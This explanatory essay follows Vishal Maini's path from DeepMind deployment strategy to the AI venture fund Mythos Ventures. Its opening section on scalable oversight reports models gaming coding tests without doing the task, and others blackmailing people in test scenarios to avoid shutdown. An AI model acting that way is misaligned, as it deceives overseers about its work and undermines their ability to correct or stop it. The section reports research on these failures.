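Recent tests support AI-assisted judging, with limits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined a weaker model judging a stronger model's answers. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the stronger model's defense, or a debate that included a critic. As the title indicates, debate helped the judge.

The same paper summarizes a less encouraging 2025 result by Engels and colleagues, who compared several oversight methods in four games, including a debate game and one about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. To counter this, developers using recursive reward modeling could make each new agent only slightly more capable than its assistant. That would require a longer chain,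 with more opportunities for errors to accumulate.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) treats the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes as a challenge for scalable oversight. More information may not correct this weakness in judges. An assistant that shares a user's mistaken belief could make the user more confident without improving the user's judgment.

Leike gave a mixed account in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Reward hacking, earlier seen in Atari games, now appeared in programming. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, often found ways to pass the tests for its code without properly doing the task. Some models of that period would also blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with example conversations, new training tasks and artificial data for its reward models. Leike reported that this kind of misbehavior had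 fallen to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

Leike works for the company that makes these models, and much of the evidence comes from tests in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. Leike called this the best available measure but "very imperfect". The measure depends on the judging model, much as the Atari agents' predicted scores depended on the reward model. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the near-zero figure suggests.

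There was much less progress on what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success. Anthropic's research on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025 but made little progress, and the team did not know why. Their best guess was that extra reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels, which left their methods little to improve. Leike added that people could still read and understand most of what models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work the same way once they could not. Models have become much stronger since then.

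The evidence so far favors the 2018 assumption for tasks whose results a computer or a person can check, such as much of mathematics and programming, but the question is unsettled for open-ended work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, compared recursive reward modeling with debate and process reward models and concluded that it was too early to rank them for agents in practical use.

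## From deployment strategy to venture capital (2020 to 2026)

In 2020 Maini moved from communications to co-lead AGI deployment strategy at DeepMind, a job they held until 2021, according to the career profile *Vishal Maini*. *Investing Profile*, an entry in NFX's investor directory, dates the job from 2018 to 2022. The entry probably combines Maini's whole time at the company into one job, since the career profile lists separate posts for 2018–20 and for 2022.

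The two safety texts of 2018 are mostly about how to build a system that does what it should. Deployment strategy deals with the decisions that follow, which often involve trade-offs. Releasing a system early, for example, lets outsiders find faults while it is still fairly weak, but may push competitors to release theirs sooner.

Maini's biography on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username vishal, gives the most detail about the work. It describes the field as "strategy & governance" and lists nine focus areas: deployment, safety, scenario planning, education, recruiting, norm-shaping, positive futures, trust and coordination, and supporting promising ventures. Most of these concern people and institutions rather than software. Norm-shaping, for instance, means influencing what AI developers consider acceptable practice. Supporting promising ventures later became Maini's full-time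 job.

Neither the profile nor the biography names a publication from this job. Companies usually keep product release plans confidential, so Maini may have written a good deal that was never published. It is unclear what Maini recommended and whether DeepMind followed it.

### Careers as startups

Maini's comments on the Forum are undated and are about careers, not AI. In one, Maini mentions never having talked online before with people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

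Maini advised talented generalists to gain skills, contacts, money and credibility as fast as they could, and to leave direct impact for later. Maini also encouraged them to ask how their present work might lead to a win 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger, and what their "Move 37" is, a reference to a surprising move by AlphaGo. A saying that Maini tentatively attributed to the technology executive Sheryl Sandberg holds that anyone offered a seat on a rocket ship should take it without asking which seat. For people early in their careers, Maini added, "don't ask which rocket ship, either." The one firm condition was to avoid value drift, the gradual loss of their original values. Maini thought that technical and research careers probably follow different patterns.

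The advice treats young people the way a venture capitalist treats young companies. An investor can own shares in thirty companies and do well if one succeeds enormously, whereas a person has only one career. The argument is therefore stronger for a community, which benefits from a few extreme successes, than for the members who take the risks. Maini partly allowed for this by recommending the approach for top talent "in aggregate".

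The condition about value drift also matters a lot. People at a fast-growing company gain money, status and colleagues who believe in the company's work, and any of these can change their values without their noticing. Maini told readers to build systems that prevent this but did not describe any.

### Convergent Research and Concordia

According to the profile, Maini spent part of 2022 as entrepreneur in residence at Convergent Research, a title for experienced people who develop new ventures within an organization. Convergent sets up focused research organizations, which are nonprofits run like startups, each with a full-time team, one technical goal and a lifespan of around five years. They suit projects, such as building a dataset or an instrument for a whole field, that need more engineering than a university laboratory can manage but would not earn enough to interest a company. The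 profile does not name a project that Maini worked on.

NFX also lists Maini as an adviser to Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety organization. The entry has no dates, and the same list marks Maini's long-finished jobs at Upstart as "present". Without a statement from Concordia or Maini, the role is unconfirmed.

### The first fund

Maini founded Mythos Ventures in San Francisco in 2023 to invest in AI companies at their earliest stages. Mythos Ventures Fund I (2023), a notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission dated August 14, reports a first sale on July 30 and a total to date of $12,502,000 from 51 investors. The average investment was about $245,000, and the minimum was $10,000. The notice does not mention Maini, but it is consistent with Bloomberg's report six weeks later that the fund had raised $14 million from more than four dozen investors. Maini told Bloomberg that raising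 a first fund had been "rough", despite general enthusiasm for AI.

In its launch post, Mythos Ventures named Metaplanet, Delphi Ventures and The Operating Group as backers, along with individual founders, technologists and investors. Bloomberg referred to The Operating Group as Coin Operated Group. Altss' directory entry *Mythos Ventures* lists Jonathan Eng and Paul Gu as Maini's partners at the firm.

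The firm has no connection with Anthropic's AI model Mythos, which Fortune reported in May 2026 was coming soon.

By the time of the launch Mythos had invested in four companies, one of which was still secret. The other three were:

- **Elicit**, which makes an AI research assistant. It grew out of a nonprofit laboratory, Ought, and became a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as profit. Mythos took part in its $9 million funding round, as did Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.
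- **Monumental Labs**, which builds factories where robots carve stone.
- **ValueBase**, which estimates property values automatically. Its aim is to make possible a tax of the kind the economist Henry George proposed, on the value of land but not of the buildings on it. To collect such a tax, a government has to know what each plot would be worth without its building.

### Three criteria and a promise

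Mythos Ventures looks for "AGI-proof" companies, meaning those whose business models will not predictably become obsolete as AI becomes more advanced and general. The firm uses this criterion because it expects future AI systems to exceed human performance on "virtually all cognitive tasks" unless regulation prevents it. If a startup's only advantage is clever software, rivals could then use AI to write the same software. The startup needs an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy with AI alone, such as factories, exclusive data or a license.

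Monumental Labs fits this criterion well because it needs machines and stone. Elicit is a harder case because its purpose, according to the launch post, is to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning", which general systems will do better than people if the forecast is right. Elicit would need some other protection, such as the trust of the researchers who use it.

The forecast has no date beyond "the coming years", but it is more definite than the 2017 primer, which reported widely differing estimates. Maini also told Bloomberg that AI was the transformational technology for space exploration, climate change, longevity and health care, and that "humans are still in the driver's seat". If the forecast is right, people will stay in control only if AI systems much more capable than humans still act on human intentions. This is the agent alignment problem from Maini's 2018 paper, and neither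 the interview nor the launch post explains how to solve it.

The firm's next criterion is non-incremental advancement, meaning that a product should be at least ten times better than what both established companies and new AI companies offer. Venture funds usually lose money on many of their investments and rely on a few very large successes to offset the losses, so modest improvements are of little use to them. Maini applies the same reasoning in his career advice.

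The last criterion concerns prosocial technologies, which benefit people other than the customer. They might address the root of a social problem, as ValueBase hopes to, or help civilization withstand a global catastrophe. The launch post compares advanced AI to nuclear and biological weapons because it could kill large numbers of people if someone used it as a weapon or deployed it unsafely. The firm promised to help reduce "baseline AI risk" by analyzing risk during due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying a stake) and by helping the industry develop and adopt safety protocols. It also offered founders advice on long-term safety and governance.

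The promise is vague because the launch post does not define baseline risk, describe the analysis or give a level of risk at which the firm would refuse to invest.

### The portfolio since 2023

The investment most relevant to AI safety came in August 2024. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) lists Mythos among the investors in Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools that show developers what is happening inside a model and let them change it. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, and one of its stated aims is to reduce catastrophic risks. Its work would count as assurance in the scheme Maini published with Ortega in 2018.

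Goodfire later raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Mythos among the investors in that round, though its list ends with "and others".

Information about the rest of the portfolio comes from directories and is less certain. Pipeseed's *Mythos Ventures* lists investments up to September 2025 in Perceptive Space (forecasts for spacecraft operators), Keeper (dating), Heritable Agriculture (plant breeding), Orchard Robotics (farming) and Datawizz (AI software), and further rounds for Monumental Labs and ValueBase. It also lists a token sale by a cryptocurrency lender, but that entry may belong to a different firm, since Briter's *Mythos Venture Partners* describes a cryptocurrency investor with almost the same name that also dates from 2023.

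The directories disagree on basic facts. Pipeseed counts "more than 9" companies, while Superscout lists 30 as of March 2026 and places the firm in New York. The higher number is plausible, since $14 million would pay for 28 investments of $500,000, the usual size according to NFX, ignoring fees and follow-on investments. Bloomberg and NFX give a range of $100,000 to $1 million per investment, but Altss and Superscout put the upper limit at $2 million, perhaps because the firm now has more money. Altss also says the firm was founded in 2026, which cannot be right because it raised money in 2023. That may be the year the firm registered with the SEC as an investment adviser.

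Maini's firm appears to have a second fund. Mythos Ventures Fund II (2025), a notice to the SEC dated October 23, 2025, announced a private offering. The fund's name and number suggest the link to Maini's firm, and the notice, like the first, came from a Delaware partnership with an address in Washington State.

### Can a small investor reduce AI risk?

Goodfire is the best argument that a venture fund can make AI safer. Developers who understand what a model is doing are more likely to catch dangerous behavior before release. If they will pay for tools that help them do this, interpretability can attract far more money than charity is likely to provide. Goodfire's $150 million round was more than ten times the size of Mythos's first fund. An investor who helps such a company at the start can have an effect out of proportion to the amount invested.

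That depends on whether the company needed the help. Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's first round, and Mythos and five other firms joined. If Mythos kept to its stated maximum of $1 million, it supplied at most a seventh of the money, and the others could probably have covered that. Its advice may have helped more than its money, since a company of a few people can change its plans easily, but there is no public evidence of what it advised.

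Turning companies down has even less effect. Investors had put billions of dollars into AI startups in the year before Mythos launched, so a founder Mythos refused on safety grounds could try many others. The risk analysis would matter much more if other investors adopted the same standard, so the promise to spread safety protocols across the industry may be more important than the promise to analyze the firm's own investments.

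One objection to the fund is that its investments could speed up the development of systems that the firm itself considers dangerous. The launch post lists hardware, infrastructure and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) among the firm's investment areas, and funding any of these could have that effect. Companies that only use AI contribute indirectly, because they pay model developers, who can spend the income on training stronger models. None of the companies named above appears to develop general-purpose models, so the fund's own contribution is probably slight.

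Safety products can speed up AI development too. Deng promoted interpretability partly as a way to avoid expensive retraining, and a developer who saves money on retraining can spend it on making models more capable. A research assistant like Elicit can help both AI safety researchers and people developing more powerful AI.

Mythos also has a conflict of interest, because the people who assess a company's risks stand to profit if it grows, and the fund's investors expect a return. The fund may lose money when the safest choice is to delay or abandon a product. Two things reduce the conflict. Elicit and Goodfire are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh their public purpose against profit. And a company that really is AGI-proof should keep its value whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so its investors have less reason than an AI laboratory's investors to want rapid advances.

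Even a careful venture fund can't pay for safety work that nobody will buy, such as free tests that any developer could use. Focused research organizations fill the same gap in science. *Mike McCormick* (Shaughnessy, 2025) is an interview with the founder of Halcyon, who left venture capital to address this gap with a different structure, a combined nonprofit and investment fund for making advanced AI secure. A nonprofit can give grants to projects without customers, while a fund invests in those that can earn money.

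Mythos is too small to speed up AI noticeably or to make it safe. Its effect on risk, like its financial return, probably depends on one or two companies. Goodfire makes a small benefit more likely than a small harm.

It is harder to tell whether the firm has kept its promise. There is no known public report on this, though the firm may have reported privately to its investors. The launch post and the Bloomberg interview of 2023 remain the fullest known statements of Maini's views as an investor. A useful public report would explain how the firm assesses risk and how often it has turned down a company as a result.
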